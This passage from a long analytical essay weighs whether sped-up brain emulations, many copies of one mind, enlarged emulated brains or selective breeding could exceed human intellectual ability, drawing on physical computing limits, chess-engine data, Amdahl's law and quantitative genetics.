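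Sandberg measures the delays by dividing the time a signal takes to cross a system by the duration of one basic step, and he calls the result *S*. A human brain has an *S* of about 1, since a signal crosses it in roughly the time a neuron takes to respond. For an emulation spread over the Earth and running at 10,000 times the speed of a biological brain, *S* would be about 425,000, so each neuron could go through hundreds of thousands of steps before a signal reached it from the far side.

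His planet-sized design, Zeus, is a nearly solid ball of diamond-like carbon with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the Earth's mass. It could not be much bigger, because beyond a radius of about 9,760 kilometres, about a seventh of Jupiter's, the pressure would break the bonds between the atoms in diamond. Each processor is 0.3 millimetres across, the distance light travels in the trillionth of a second that one of its switches takes to operate. Each is linked to about 100 others, and 99 per cent of those links go to near neighbours.

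Even so, the remaining 1 per cent of links take up about 2,200 times as much room as the nodes. Zeus is almost entirely cable, with a layer of nodes 1,350 metres thick on the outside. The long cables carry light. *Brain Efficiency*, an online post about the energy cost of computing, explains that light suits long distances because it wastes far less energy, but that its wavelength makes the components too bulky for the wiring inside a chip.

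Sandberg gives Zeus 5 × 10³⁷ nodes. This seems to be a slip, because a layer of that thickness has room for only about 5 × 10²⁸ nodes of the size he specifies. His figure of up to 10⁴⁹ operations per second depends on the node count, so it should also be about a billion times smaller. At the molecular density above, one node has room to store the synapses of five human brains, so I would describe Zeus as an immense population of mind-sized units rather than a single mind. Sandberg himself assumes that the nodes are semi-independent.

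The next design, Uranos, is a swarm of structures that orbit a star at the Earth's distance from the Sun and are powered by its light. It can use about 3 × 10²⁵ watts, compared with 10¹⁰ for Zeus. Signals between distant parts take 660 seconds on average, which would feel like 76 days to a mind sped up 10,000 times and 21 years to one sped up a million times. The last design, Chronos, is a ball of quark matter about 100 kilometres in size. It would be much faster than the others, but it requires stable structures within the quark matter, and Sandberg says nobody knows whether these can exist at that density.

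### Heat and energy

Energy matters because erasing information produces heat. Before a computer resets a memory cell to zero, the cell could hold either a 0 or a 1, and afterwards it can hold only a 0. The cell has become more orderly, so by the laws of thermodynamics something else has to become less orderly, and the computer pays by giving off heat. The minimum cost of erasing one bit, known as Landauer's limit, is

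*E* = *k*<sub>B</sub> *T* ln 2,

where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature that is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 3 kelvin, about the temperature of empty space, it is a hundred times less, which is why Sandberg keeps Zeus at 4 kelvin.

Present chips are far from this limit. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publishers call a rough research note, estimates that chips' energy efficiency could improve roughly three-million-fold. One joule is enough to erase at most 3 × 10²⁰ bits, and a low-precision arithmetic operation erases about ten, so the limit is around 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. The best chips manage about 10¹³. The current way of making chips seems to allow only about a 200-fold improvement.

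One copy of a human brain wouldn't need a planet's worth of energy. Simulating it in as much detail as the mouse cortex was simulated on the Fugaku supercomputer would take about 2 × 10²¹ operations per second. That would require 200 megawatts at 10¹³ operations per joule, or about 67 watts at Landauer's limit, a little over three times what a living brain uses. The real figure would be higher if the simulation needed more precise arithmetic.

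Landauer's limit also helps estimate how much computing a copy needs, a method Open Philanthropy lists among several. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which at body temperature is enough power to erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If each basic operation in the brain erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more operations per second than that. Sotala cites Sandberg and Bostrom's range of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ operations per second for an emulation, the top of which is more than a thousand times this maximum. An emulation might still need 10²⁵, but only because its builders didn't know which details they could leave out.

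Heat is a much bigger problem for a planet-sized machine than for a single copy. A ball produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface. According to Sandberg's formula, a ball that stays below 1,000 kelvin can have a radius of at most 170 kilometres divided by its heat output in watts per cubic metre. A living brain gives off about 15,000 watts per cubic metre, so a solid ball with the same output could have a radius of only 11 metres. An Earth-sized ball would have to produce over half a million times less heat per cubic metre than a brain does. Pumped coolant, large radiators in space and breaking the machine into separate pieces would help.

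Zeus gets around this with reversible computing. Landauer's limit does not apply to reversible operations, because they lose no information and the machine could in principle run them backwards. Zeus can erase only 2.6 × 10³² bits per second. Even if each node counts as a single processor, fewer than one operation in 100 million could erase a bit. Correcting errors and dealing with an unpredictable outside world both erase bits, so a machine like this would do best on long problems that it could work through undisturbed.

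### Pointless, or only slow to consult itself?

Some writers think light-speed delays defeat the purpose of a very large mind. In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, the engineer Keith Henson considers uploaded humans who run a million times faster than biological ones. He gets that figure by comparing the clock rates of computers and brains, but his point about delay doesn't depend on it. According to a passage in *Henson On Ems*, a mind cannot "be of one mind" if light delays keep much of it out of touch with the current situation.

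Laughlin makes a similar argument by counting how many signals can cross a brain one after another. A human lifetime is long enough for about two trillion crossings. By his measure, a mind as wide as the Earth would need about 2,700 years for the same number. He argues that a mind the size of the solar system would need longer than the age of the universe. That last estimate seems too pessimistic, since a mind as wide as Neptune's orbit would need about two billion years, though this would still be very slow.

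Sandberg thinks a large mind could cope with the delays by working in layers. Human brains already do this to some extent. Fast low-level systems handle most perception and movement, and slower systems are used when needed. People still experience themselves as a single mind, though some of what they do begins several hundred milliseconds before they are aware of it. Sandberg suggests a much larger mind could have more layers, with the slowest at the top, and that the top layer would hardly notice how slow it was.

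This is plausible for a mind designed from scratch. It does less for a copied brain, because rearranging the layers of von Neumann's brain to suit a planet would mean inventing a new mind. How much the delay hurts also depends on the work. Parts of a machine that are searching a huge set of possibilities can run for hours without exchanging data. In a chain of reasoning where each step depends on the last, sending a step to the other side of the planet only wastes time. A planet-sized mind could therefore be useful for large searches, but it would be least useful for the sustained thinking that makes people want to copy von Neumann.

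### A planet full of copies

Separate copies avoid most of these problems, since each one can be small enough to run at full speed. The size of the planet then determines how many copies can run, and energy is likely to run out before space does. In the estimate based on present chips, a simplified copy running at five times life speed needs 20,000 H100s, which draw about 14 megawatts. Forethought estimates that AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, and that solar power captured on Earth could eventually supply 300,000 times what those chips use. That would power about 75 to 225 million copies, or 15 to 45 billion if chips became 200 times more efficient at this work.

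Builders could also run fewer copies faster. According to the website for *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson's book about a society of emulations, the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed. So the power that runs 75 to 225 million copies at five times life speed would run about 40,000 to 110,000 at 10,000 times, if anyone could build hardware that fast.

The delays would now occur between copies instead of inside them. According to the same site, emulations can meet comfortably in virtual reality if signals between them take less time than their reactions. With a reaction time of a fifth of a subjective second and a round trip for each signal, copies running at 10,000 times human speed could hold a conversation within about 3 kilometres of each other, and copies running at a million times human speed could do so within 30 metres. Copies farther apart would have to write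 to each other instead. A reply from the other side of the planet would take 14 minutes of subjective time at the lower speed and about a day at the higher one.

In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, Henson asks how much delay a society can tolerate before it breaks up, and mentions the Roman Empire, though he isn't sure how far the comparison applies. Delay doesn't seem very worrying for a single planet. Roman officials often waited weeks for a reply, and scientists did much good work together by post. Light delays would not stop millions of von Neumanns from cooperating, though whether they would be more intelligent than one is a separate question.

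### Adding new neurons

The most interesting use of planet-sized hardware would be to run an enlarged brain, because it might think better, rather than just adding speed or more copies. It is also the use we have the least evidence about.

Emulating a brain in software removes some of the obstacles to making it bigger. Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick's *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain* puts the maximum effective diameter of a human brain at 10 to 20 centimetres, about its current size. An emulation doesn't have to fit in a skull. Its programmers also decide how long each simulated signal takes, so a bigger brain need not have longer delays, as long as the hardware is fast enough. Sotala counts the freedom to add hardware as an advantage of digital minds, but new neurons are useless until someone decides what to connect them to.

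Suppose the builders want ten times as many neurons, 860 billion instead of 86 billion. If each new neuron has about 1,160 synapses, as in the original, the enlarged brain needs 900 trillion new synapses, and the share of other neurons that each neuron connects to falls to a tenth. Keeping the share the same would take a hundred times as many synapses as the original has. The builders couldn't learn from any human brain which option is better, or whether the extra neurons should go to memory, vision or planning. They would also have to choose the strength of each new synapse, because the new neurons do nothing if the strengths are zero and feed noise into a brain that was working well if they are random.

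The new neurons would also have to learn. The original brain took about twenty years to grow up, and a larger one would probably need more experience to use its capacity. Stephen Wolfram notes in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* that, with current methods, the computing needed to train an artificial neural network is roughly proportional to its number of connections times the amount of data. If that held for an enlarged brain, one with ten times the connections and ten times the experience would take a hundred times the computing to train.

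Wolfram, a software designer who has written a good deal about the theory of computation, also speculates about what a bigger brain could do. He thinks it could handle many more concepts than the 30,000 or so that have common words, and hold more in mind than the five to seven items most adults manage. It might also see analogies between distant fields that no one person can master. He points out that artificial networks have gained new abilities as they grew. But he doesn't expect more neurons alone to produce a mind that follows several trains of thought at once and merges them, which he thinks would take a different architecture. The evidence from artificial networks is encouraging but indirect, because engineers usually train a large network from the start, whereas the builders here would be adding to an adult brain.

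In his reply to Caplan, Carl relied on the link between brain size and intelligence among humans. Brain-scan studies generally find a correlation of about 0.2 to 0.3, so differences in size account for less than a tenth of the variation in test scores. The correlation is consistent with extra tissue causing higher scores but doesn't prove it. It also comes from people whose brains mostly differ in size by 10 or 20 per cent, so it is a poor guide to a brain ten times the normal size.

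Comparisons between species also suggest that size helps only when the wiring makes good use of it. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* observes that a cow's brain is more than 100 times the size of a mouse's, but the cow isn't any smarter. Scientific American reports elsewhere that an elephant's brain is five million times as large as a honeybee's, and that signals take over 100 times longer to cross it. The builders of planet-sized hardware would have to invent wiring that makes good use of its size.

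They could at least experiment without risking the original emulation, by adding neurons to a duplicate and giving both the same unsolved problems. If the duplicate got worse, they could discard the changes and try another design. An upbringing ten times as long as a human one would last 200 subjective years. Each attempt would take about a week at 10,000 times life speed, if the simulated world ran equally fast, but forty years at five times life speed.

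## Whether a faster mind is a more intelligent one

A planet's worth of hardware would mostly let us run more copies of a brain, and nobody yet knows how to add new neurons to an existing brain, so the copied-brain argument depends mainly on speed. Its last step assumes that a copy of von Neumann's brain running at 10,000 times biological speed would be more intelligent than von Neumann was. Chalmers would not accept this assumption, because he treats speed and intelligence as independent.

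A faster copy of von Neumann would certainly get more done by any deadline. It is much less clear whether it could solve a problem that he would never have solved, however long he lived. Some problems lie between these cases, because he could have solved them in 500 years but not in the 53 he lived. A copy that solved one of these would have done something no human has time to do, even if von Neumann could have had every one of its thoughts. It would then exceed the highest observed ability, provided ability means what a mind can actually achieve.

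### A thesis in an afternoon

Bostrom's arithmetic is sound when he says that a fast copy could write a thesis in an afternoon or do a thousand years of work in a day. At 10,000 times life speed, a four-hour afternoon gives the copy 40,000 subjective hours, or just over four and a half years. At a million times, an eight-hour day gives it 913 years. These are calendar years, so they include time for sleep and weekends. A copy that never rested would finish a four-year thesis, at 1,900 working hours a year, in about 46 minutes at the slower of the two speeds.

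*On the potential of superfast minds* quotes Bostrom's example of a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, which watches a friend's dropped teacup fall for several hours. This overstates the time for an ordinary drop, since a cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which the mind would experience as about 75 minutes. For the fall to seem to last three hours, the cup would have to drop nearly six metres.

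Running a copied brain faster lets it complete more sequential steps of thought in the same time. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky calls this serial causal depth and argues that it accounts for most of the difference between the eleventh century and the twenty-first. Nobody could invent the transistor until someone had discovered electricity. Hiring more people does little to shorten such a sequence, but a faster thinker gets through it sooner. Neurons in a living brain fire only about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second takes at most about a hundred sequential steps, however many neurons work in parallel.

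Andrew Wiles spent about seven years on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A copied brain running at 10,000 times normal speed would experience seven years in about six hours. But Wiles built on results that other mathematicians had proved in the decades before him. A copy of von Neumann, who died in 1957, would have to prove those results itself or read them first. Bostrom's examples show how much time the copy would have, but we can't infer from that alone how much it would discover.

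### Vinge's dog

Applied to people, the argument from Vinge's sped-up dog runs:

1. A dog's mind run faster is still a dog's mind.
2. No amount of a dog's thinking produces human insight.
3. So speed alone does not lift a mind to a higher kind of thinking.
4. A human mind run faster is still a human mind.
5. So a fast human mind would never reach the insights of a higher kind of mind.

Hardly anyone would dispute the first four steps. The last step needs a further premise, that some insights are as far beyond people as algebra is beyond dogs. Nothing about dogs supports that premise, so anyone who uses the dog example to prove that fast humans would hit a ceiling is assuming the conclusion. The example does prove the weaker claim that speed does not make every mind more intelligent, since that takes only one counterexample.

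The dog makes no progress because it doesn't build on its earlier thinking. It does most of its learning in its first few years, and it can't write anything down or combine two ideas to make a third, so a thousand years of thinking would mostly repeat what it did in the tenth. A working mathematician at fifty still proves things she couldn't have proved at forty, and humanity has kept making discoveries for thousands of years. A sped-up person would therefore differ from the dog at least at the start, but the question is how long one person could go on before levelling off.

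Some people stop improving early in some subjects. Yudkowsky points out that many people have tried to learn linear algebra and failed, and he thinks some probably never could. Running a copy of such a person's brain at 10,000 times normal speed might produce 10,000 times as many failed attempts. Von Neumann had no trouble with any mathematics of his day, but nobody knows whether he would have had trouble with mathematics that does not exist yet.

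Speed can sometimes make up for poor judgement. In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. It examined about 200 million positions a second, while Yudkowsky puts Kasparov's rate at about two. (He gives Deep Blue two billion, ten times IBM's figure.) Deep Blue judged each position crudely by a grandmaster's standards, but it won because chess breaks down into small steps that a crude player can carry out, and it could carry out enormous numbers of them. Extra time helps a person more than a dog because a person can follow each step of a long proof, while a dog can't carry out even the small steps of algebra.

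### Speed compared with what?

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter distinguishes speed from intelligence by imagining a society of simulated people in a simulated world, all running on one computer. If the computer's speed doubles, the people think twice as fast, but their clocks, conversations and experiments also run twice as fast, so nobody inside notices a difference or becomes cleverer. People outside see the society speed up until they can no longer follow it, and its output may look like noise to them. Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018) starts from the same observation, that nothing would change if everything sped up equally.

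Hutter's point holds for a sealed world, but not for a copy that works for living people, whose speed has not changed. Suppose a client speaks at 150 words a minute to a copy running at 10,000 times life speed. To the copy, one word arrives about every 67 minutes, and a twenty-word question takes most of a day. If the client then waits one minute for the answer, the copy has a week to prepare it. Because the copy can give a week's thought to every question and still answer within a minute, it is more capable than the original by any test of behaviour.

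The copy would still write more than anyone could read. At 10,000 times human speed, a copy that writes 1,000 words per subjective hour produces ten million words in an hour of outside time. A client reading 250 words a minute gets through 15,000 of them in that hour, or about one in 670. The copy would have to summarize its work, which is easier for some kinds of work than others. People can usually check a proof in far less time than it took to find, and they can test a machine without reading the designer's notes, but a thousand years of philosophy might be much harder to pass on.

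The copy would also see the outside world poorly. Sandberg notes that the world is dim and noisy to fast sensors because less light and sound reach them in each interval. At 10,000 times life speed, a camera that gathered light for a tenth of a subjective second would gather it for only ten microseconds of real time. An office lit at 500 lux would look as dark to the copy as 0.05 lux looks to a living person, which is dimmer than a landscape under a full moon.

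### What more thinking time buys

Chess provides the best measurements of how ability grows with thinking time, because anyone can give a program exactly twice as long to choose a move. Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 per cent against them, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91 per cent.

The web page *time odds matches* reports tests in which two strong programs each played about 5,000 games against itself, with one side given more thinking time than the other.

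| Thinking time | Gain for Stockfish 14 | Gain for Komodo Dragon 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 seconds | 37 Elo | 55 Elo |
| From 2 to 4 seconds | 35 Elo | 47 Elo |
| From 4 to 8 seconds | 15 Elo | 44 Elo |
| From 8 to 16 seconds | 27 Elo | 34 Elo |

Komodo gained less with each doubling. Stockfish's gains were less regular, perhaps by chance, but the later ones were also smaller. Data from the Stockfish project fit this pattern. In *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games* (2023), making the program 1 per cent faster added 2.1 Elo in short test games but only 1.43 in games six times as long.

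A 10,000-fold speed-up is a little over thirteen doublings. If every doubling after the fourth gave Komodo another 34 points, the total gain would be about 500 points. If the gains kept shrinking by about seven points each time, it would be about 250. In chess, then, running 10,000 times faster adds roughly the difference between a new grandmaster and Magnus Carlsen, the world champion in December 2021, whose rating of 2,856 that month was 356 points above the 2,500 required for the grandmaster title.

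That gain in ability is real but small for so much speed. A chess position usually has around thirty legal moves, so a player who checks every line has to examine thirty times as many positions to look one move further ahead, counting each side's moves separately. With 10,000 times as much time, such a player sees less than three moves further. Good programs skip unpromising lines and can gain up to twice as many extra moves. Sotala describes a similar problem outside chess, where the world is hard to predict and looking further ahead takes exponentially more effort because there are more possibilities to consider.

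Some of the shrinkage is specific to chess. Perfect play probably leads to a draw, so two nearly perfect players have little left to gain. The forum thread *Doubling of time control* includes engine results from 2016 in which the first doubling added 144 points and the second 133. In March 2026 a poster in another thread, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, wrote that a doubling used to add about 70 points and now adds almost nothing for the top engines. He guessed that the gains would be bigger in a version of chess without draws. These are only forum posts, but they suggest that extra time helps players more when they are far from perfect, as everyone may be on an unsolved problem in mathematics.

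People also play chess better with more time. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used a chess program to check grandmasters' moves, and found that the same players made more and larger blunders in rapid games, at less than thirty seconds a move, than in slow games, at about three minutes a move. Sigman et al. (2010) cite this result and add that a player's strength in normal games predicts their results less well as play gets faster. Quick and slow thinking seem to draw on partly different skills. This matters when choosing a brain to copy, because von Neumann was famous for how quickly he thought, and a slower mathematician might make better use of an extra thousand years.

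One large data set seems to point the other way. In *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022) analysed more than 80,000 moves from almost 1,600 professional games. They left out each player's first fifteen moves, which players often memorise, and compared the rest with a chess engine's choices. Faster moves were better on average. Neuroscience News reported on research of this kind under the title *Thinking Longer Leads to Worse Decisions*, which implies that the extra time causes the worse decisions.

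A more likely explanation is that players think longest when they are confused. Sunde and his co-authors controlled for the complexity of each position and for how close the second-best move was to the best, but a position can confuse a player in ways those measures don't capture. Among players who spent equally long on a move, those with more time left on the clock also chose better moves. So the results don't show that a player who is stuck should stop thinking.

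Chess games suggest that extra time often doesn't help someone solve a hard problem. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) studied several million recorded games and focused on endgames that computers have solved completely, so they could identify every mistake with certainty. Collins reports in *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?* that the difficulty of the position can predict errors better than the player's skill or the time available.

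Extra time on written tests seems to help only a little. In *Impact of Fewer Questions per Section on SAT I Scores* (2004), Brent Bridgeman, Catherine Trapani and Edward Curley gave American students the usual thirty minutes but fewer questions, which allowed about 50% more time per question. Verbal scores rose by less than 10 points on a scale from 200 to 800, and mathematics scores by less than 30. High scorers tended to gain more, and students who scored 400 or lower gained nothing. An increase of 50% is very far from 10,000 times as much time, and a good student can answer most test questions in a minute or two. Still, the pattern fits Vinge's example of the dog, since extra time did the most for people who already knew how to use it.

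### Waiting for the rest of the world

Thinking is only part of most research. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out what happens when part of a job speeds up and the rest does not. If a share *w* of the job can't go any faster and everything else goes *k* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*) / *k*).

The result never exceeds 1/*w*, however large *k* becomes. For example, if the scientists on a ten-year research project spend nine years thinking and one year waiting for experiments, *w* is 10 per cent.

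| Speed-up factor | Thinking | Waiting | Whole project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 years | 1 year | 10 years | 1 |
| 5 | 1.8 years | 1 year | 2.8 years | 3.6 |
| 100 | 33 days | 1 year | 1.09 years | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 8 hours | 1 year | just over 1 year | 9.99 |
| Infinite | none | 1 year | 1 year | 10 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first increases in speed. At a speed-up of nine, waiting already takes up half the project's time, and raising the speed-up from 100 to infinity saves only about another month. For this kind of work, it hardly matters whether a copied brain could run at 100 times normal speed or 10,000.

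The share of research time spent waiting varies between fields. Yudkowsky suggests that astronomers who thought twice as fast would be twice as frustrated about telescope time. Mathematics is at the other extreme, because mathematicians are limited mostly by their own thinking. He argues that most fields are closer to mathematics, since most laboratories close at night. If instruments were holding up the work, laboratories would run them around the clock, as astronomers and particle physicists do.

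That is decent evidence about researchers at life speed, but much weaker evidence about researchers at 10,000 times life speed, who would use up a day's worth of experimental results in a few seconds and then have to wait for more. Yudkowsky replies that they would work on building faster instruments, though he admits that instruments take longer to build than software does to rewrite. They could also plan their experiments better. For the fast copy in the table, the one year of waiting lasts 10,000 subjective years, which is plenty of time to draw every possible inference from old data and work out which experiments it can skip. So *w* could fall, but not to zero. As Sandberg points out, nobody can decide something before they have enough information to be reasonably sure, and fast thinkers would usually have to wait for that information.

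Even sped-up mathematicians would have to wait for their computers. A processor core that runs five billion cycles a second completes only 5,000 in each subjective second of a mind running at a million times human speed. ENIAC, a computer von Neumann worked with in the 1940s, did about 5,000 additions a second. Unless someone built faster computers, a copy of von Neumann running at that speed would find a modern core about as slow as he had found ENIAC.

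### What more copies add

When one mind can't go any faster, copies of it can share jobs that divide into parts, such as checking a million separate cases. But in its example of the tenfold faster internet search, *Superintelligence 5* says that ten people searching at once would find the fact only a little sooner than one. The post argues that a single fast mind can do anything a comparable group can do, and at least as well, because it doesn't have to split up the work or explain itself. Chess programs also lose some efficiency when they work in parallel, and in the Stockfish project's data, eight threads searching the same position have a scaling efficiency of about 83 per cent.

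The main exception is that members of a group may know different things and approach a problem differently. Copies of one person start without that advantage. If the emulation software uses no random numbers, a thousand copies that begin in the same state and receive the same question will think the same thoughts and give the same answer. A second copy would be useful only if its builders gave it a different question, different information or some randomness.

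Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that AI researchers gain almost nothing by doing the same research twice, because one copy of a blueprint is as good as two. He adds that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Einstein never accepted that chance is fundamental to quantum mechanics, and copies of him would presumably have shared that view.

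Statistics shows how much a shared blind spot costs. Suppose *n* copies each estimate some quantity, their errors all have the same variance σ², and the correlation between any two errors is *ρ*. The variance of the error in their average is

σ² × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) / *n*).

If the copies' errors are independent (*ρ* = 0), a million copies reduce the typical error a thousandfold. If *ρ* is 0.8, a million copies reduce it by only about 11 per cent, and a billion would do no better. Copies of one brain would share an education, habits of thought and favourite methods, so their errors on hard questions would probably be closely correlated. The copies would become less alike as they lived different lives, and ten subjective years in different fields might reduce the correlation a lot. However, Trammell expects human brains to be harder to diversify than artificial networks, and an emulation is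 built to reproduce a human brain faithfully.

Shared errors matter less when a right answer is easy to recognise. If each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a certain proof in a year, and the chances are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of a thousand copies finds it, and the failed attempts do no harm. A group of copies can therefore beat its best member at that kind of search. On questions of judgement, where nobody can check the answer, the copies would mostly confirm each other's mistakes.

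In 1999, Kasparov played a single game over the internet against a "World Team". More than 50,000 people took part, about 5,000 voted on a typical move, and five strong players advised them. Yudkowsky judged that the team played far better than its strongest member could have alone. Kasparov still won, after four months and 62 moves, and said he had never put so much effort into a game. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussion forum, which weakens the evidence. A team of copies of Kasparov would also differ from the World Team because every voter would be as good as he was.

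Science seems to become less efficient as more people do it. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* counted significant advances in four published lists and found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blamed poor organisation, since scientists can't read or even hear of most of each other's work. Others replied that early scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One of them had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, where the first experiments were simple and each later one was much harder than the last. A planet of von Neumann copies could remove much of the waste from poor organisation by sharing notes in a language they all understood perfectly, but they would find the remaining problems just as hard as everyone else does.

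### A thousand years in one head

The strongest reason to prefer one fast mind to many copies is that it could follow a single line of thought for centuries. No human brain has worked for much more than a hundred years, so nobody knows whether one could. Vinge had doubts, writing that a mind whose capacity never grew would, after a few thousand years, look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. At a million times life speed, 3,000 years pass in about 26 hours. His estimates are guesses, and they differ widely. Elsewhere in the same essay he says his fast prisoner would probably burn out in a few weeks of outside time, and three weeks at that speed is more than 57,000 years.

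A sped-up copy may have other memory problems before it runs out of storage. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated that people retain about a billion bits over a lifetime. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses could store one bit, there would be room for 100,000 lifetimes. But new learning changes synapses that old skills also use, and people forget a great deal within a single lifetime. A copy could keep written notes on everything, and would then have to spend more and more of its time rereading them.

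Errors in the emulation could build up over time, even though it would not age as a body does. Suppose its rule for changing synapses strengthens them by one part in 100,000 more each day than the real brain would. Nobody would notice in a month of testing. Over a thousand years, the excess would compound to nearly forty times the correct strength, and the copy would have stopped working long before then. Living brains have mechanisms that pull their activity back into a normal range, and a good emulation would need them too. Its builders could periodically compare it with a saved version, but they would struggle to tell an error from something it had learned.

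Loneliness might do damage sooner. Very few people have gone ten years without human company, and a copy running at 10,000 times human speed would live through ten years in under nine hours. It could slow down to talk to living friends, since, as Sandberg observes, the slowest participant sets the pace of a conversation. But in an hour's conversation it would give up more than a year of thinking time. Other copies could keep it company at full speed, but they would all share the same childhood memories and sense of humor.

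Sandberg suggests that people, organisations and software have a "change budget", an amount of change they can absorb before they stop being the same thing, however long that takes. A copy of von Neumann that learned and revised its opinions for a thousand years might have little in common with him. That would matter to anyone hoping to live on as an emulation, but it matters to the argument about limits only if the copy loses his ability as its personality changes.

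The builders could avoid most of these troubles by periodically starting again with a fresh copy. They could run one copy for fifty subjective years, which takes about 44 hours at 10,000 times normal speed, then load a new copy of the original and give it the previous copy's notes. If each new copy needed ten years to master the earlier work, twenty copies would do 800 years of new work in 1,000 subjective years. Human scholarship already works much like this, except that the successor is a different person and the handover is slower. The method would fail on a problem that took more than fifty years just to understand, so the builders would have to let one copy keep running and see what happened to it.

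## How selective breeding changes a trait and where it stops

A copied brain starts with the same ability as its original, however fast it runs. Selective breeding would produce new brains instead. The argument for it works only if average intelligence keeps rising for many generations and passes the human record before it stops. Nobody has tried this on people, but breeders have selected maize, chickens, mice, rats, fish and flies for long enough to show how far a trait can move and what limits the change.

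### The breeder's equation

Breeders predict the gain from one round of selection with a short formula:

*R* = *h*² × *S*.

The selection differential *S* is how far the chosen parents exceed the average of their generation. The response *R* is how far their offspring exceed that average. The heritability *h*² is the share of the parents' advantage that reaches the offspring.

Broilers, the chickens that farmers raise for meat, weighed about 0.8 kilograms at eight weeks in 1957. If the SD was 0.1 kilograms and a breeder kept the heaviest fifth of the flock as parents, the parents would average 0.94 kilograms, because the top fifth of a bell curve averages 1.4 SD above the mean. *S* is then 0.14 kilograms. Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, puts the heritability of broiler weight at about 25 per cent. The response would be 0.25 × 0.14, or 0.035 kilograms,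 so the offspring would average 0.835 kilograms.

The offspring lose three-quarters of the advantage because most of it came from things their parents can't pass on. Some parents had a warmer corner of the shed, and others had lucky pairings of gene variants, which break up because a parent passes on only one variant from each pair. But the next round of selection starts from 0.835 kilograms, and forty rounds at the same rate would add 1.4 kilograms.

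A breeder can speed this up by choosing fewer parents. Robertson (1960), in *A theory of limits in artificial selection*, says that parents in a reasonably efficient programme average one to two standard deviations above the mean. An average of one standard deviation corresponds to keeping the best 40 per cent, and two to keeping the best 6 per cent. Better information about the candidates also helps. Hill reports that when American dairy breeders added DNA data to family records, the accuracy of their predictions for young bulls rose from 0.32 to nearly 0.6.

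Strictly, the equation covers only one generation, because selection changes how common each gene variant is. To forecast further ahead, breeders often assume that infinitely many genes affect the trait, each by an infinitely small amount. Hill calls this assumption biologically unrealistic but defends it because it mostly works. The model was an excellent fit for one mouse experiment in which body fat changed fourfold, but a poor fit for a line of mice selected for how much they ate.

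### How offspring can pass every ancestor

Shuffling old gene variants can produce an animal beyond anything in its ancestry. Suppose 100 genes affect a trait, and each comes in a "plus" and a "minus" variant that are equally common. Every animal has two copies of each gene, so its number of pluses behaves like the number of heads in 200 coin tosses, with an average of 100 and an SD of about 7. In a founding population of a million, the best animal would have about 134 pluses of a possible 200.

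If selection raises the share of plus variants to nine copies in ten, the average animal has 180 of them, more than 11 SD above the old average. The chance that a particular founder had that many was about one in 10³³, so in practice no founder did. But each of those variants was already present in some founder, and selection only brought them together.

How far selection can move a trait depends heavily on how many genes affect it. If *n* genes have equal effects and each has two equally common variants, an animal with only the trait-raising variants stands √(2*n*) genetic SD above the starting average. That is 1.4 SD for one gene, 14 for a hundred and 141 for ten thousand. The more genes affect a trait, the smaller the share of its possible range that anyone will ever have seen. These figures only illustrate the principle, because real variants differ in effect size and frequency, and some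 combinations might interfere with each other.

### Using up the variation and losing it by accident

In this model the gain must end when every animal has 200 pluses, because there are no genetic differences left to select. It slows well before then because the additive genetic variance shrinks, falling to 36 per cent of its starting value when nine copies in ten are pluses.

A real herd will probably stop short of 200, because small populations lose useful variants by chance. An animal passes on only one of its two copies of a gene to each offspring, so a plus variant that few animals carry can disappear. The rate of loss depends on the effective population size, *N*<sub>e</sub>, which is roughly the number of parents that would lose variation at the same rate if all had an equal chance of leaving offspring. It is usually smaller than the headcount. For fruit flies mating freely in laboratory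 cultures, Robertson used 55 per cent of the headcount.

Robertson extended earlier work by the geneticist Motoo Kimura to find the chance that a variant eventually takes over. If its starting frequency is *q*, and animals with two copies leave a fraction *s* more offspring than animals with none, the chance is

*u* = (1 − e<sup>−2*N*<sub>e</sub>*sq*</sup>) / (1 − e<sup>−2*N*<sub>e</sub>*s*</sup>).

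The table applies this to a useful variant that starts at a frequency of 5 per cent, with *s* at 10 per cent.

| Effective number of parents | Chance that the variant takes over |
|---|---|
| 10 | 11% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

A breeder with ten parents will therefore lose most of the rare useful variants, however carefully he selects. Even one bad generation can do lasting damage. Two parents have only four copies of a gene between them, so a variant at 5 per cent has an 81 per cent chance of being absent from all four. By Robertson's calculation, a single generation with just two parents cuts the gain still possible from such variants to 14 per cent of what it was. Common variants are much safer. One that starts at 50 per cent has only about a 6 per cent chance of being absent from all four copies, so about 88 per cent of the possible gain remains. (Robertson gives 60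 per cent, which seems to be a slip.)

### Robertson's limit

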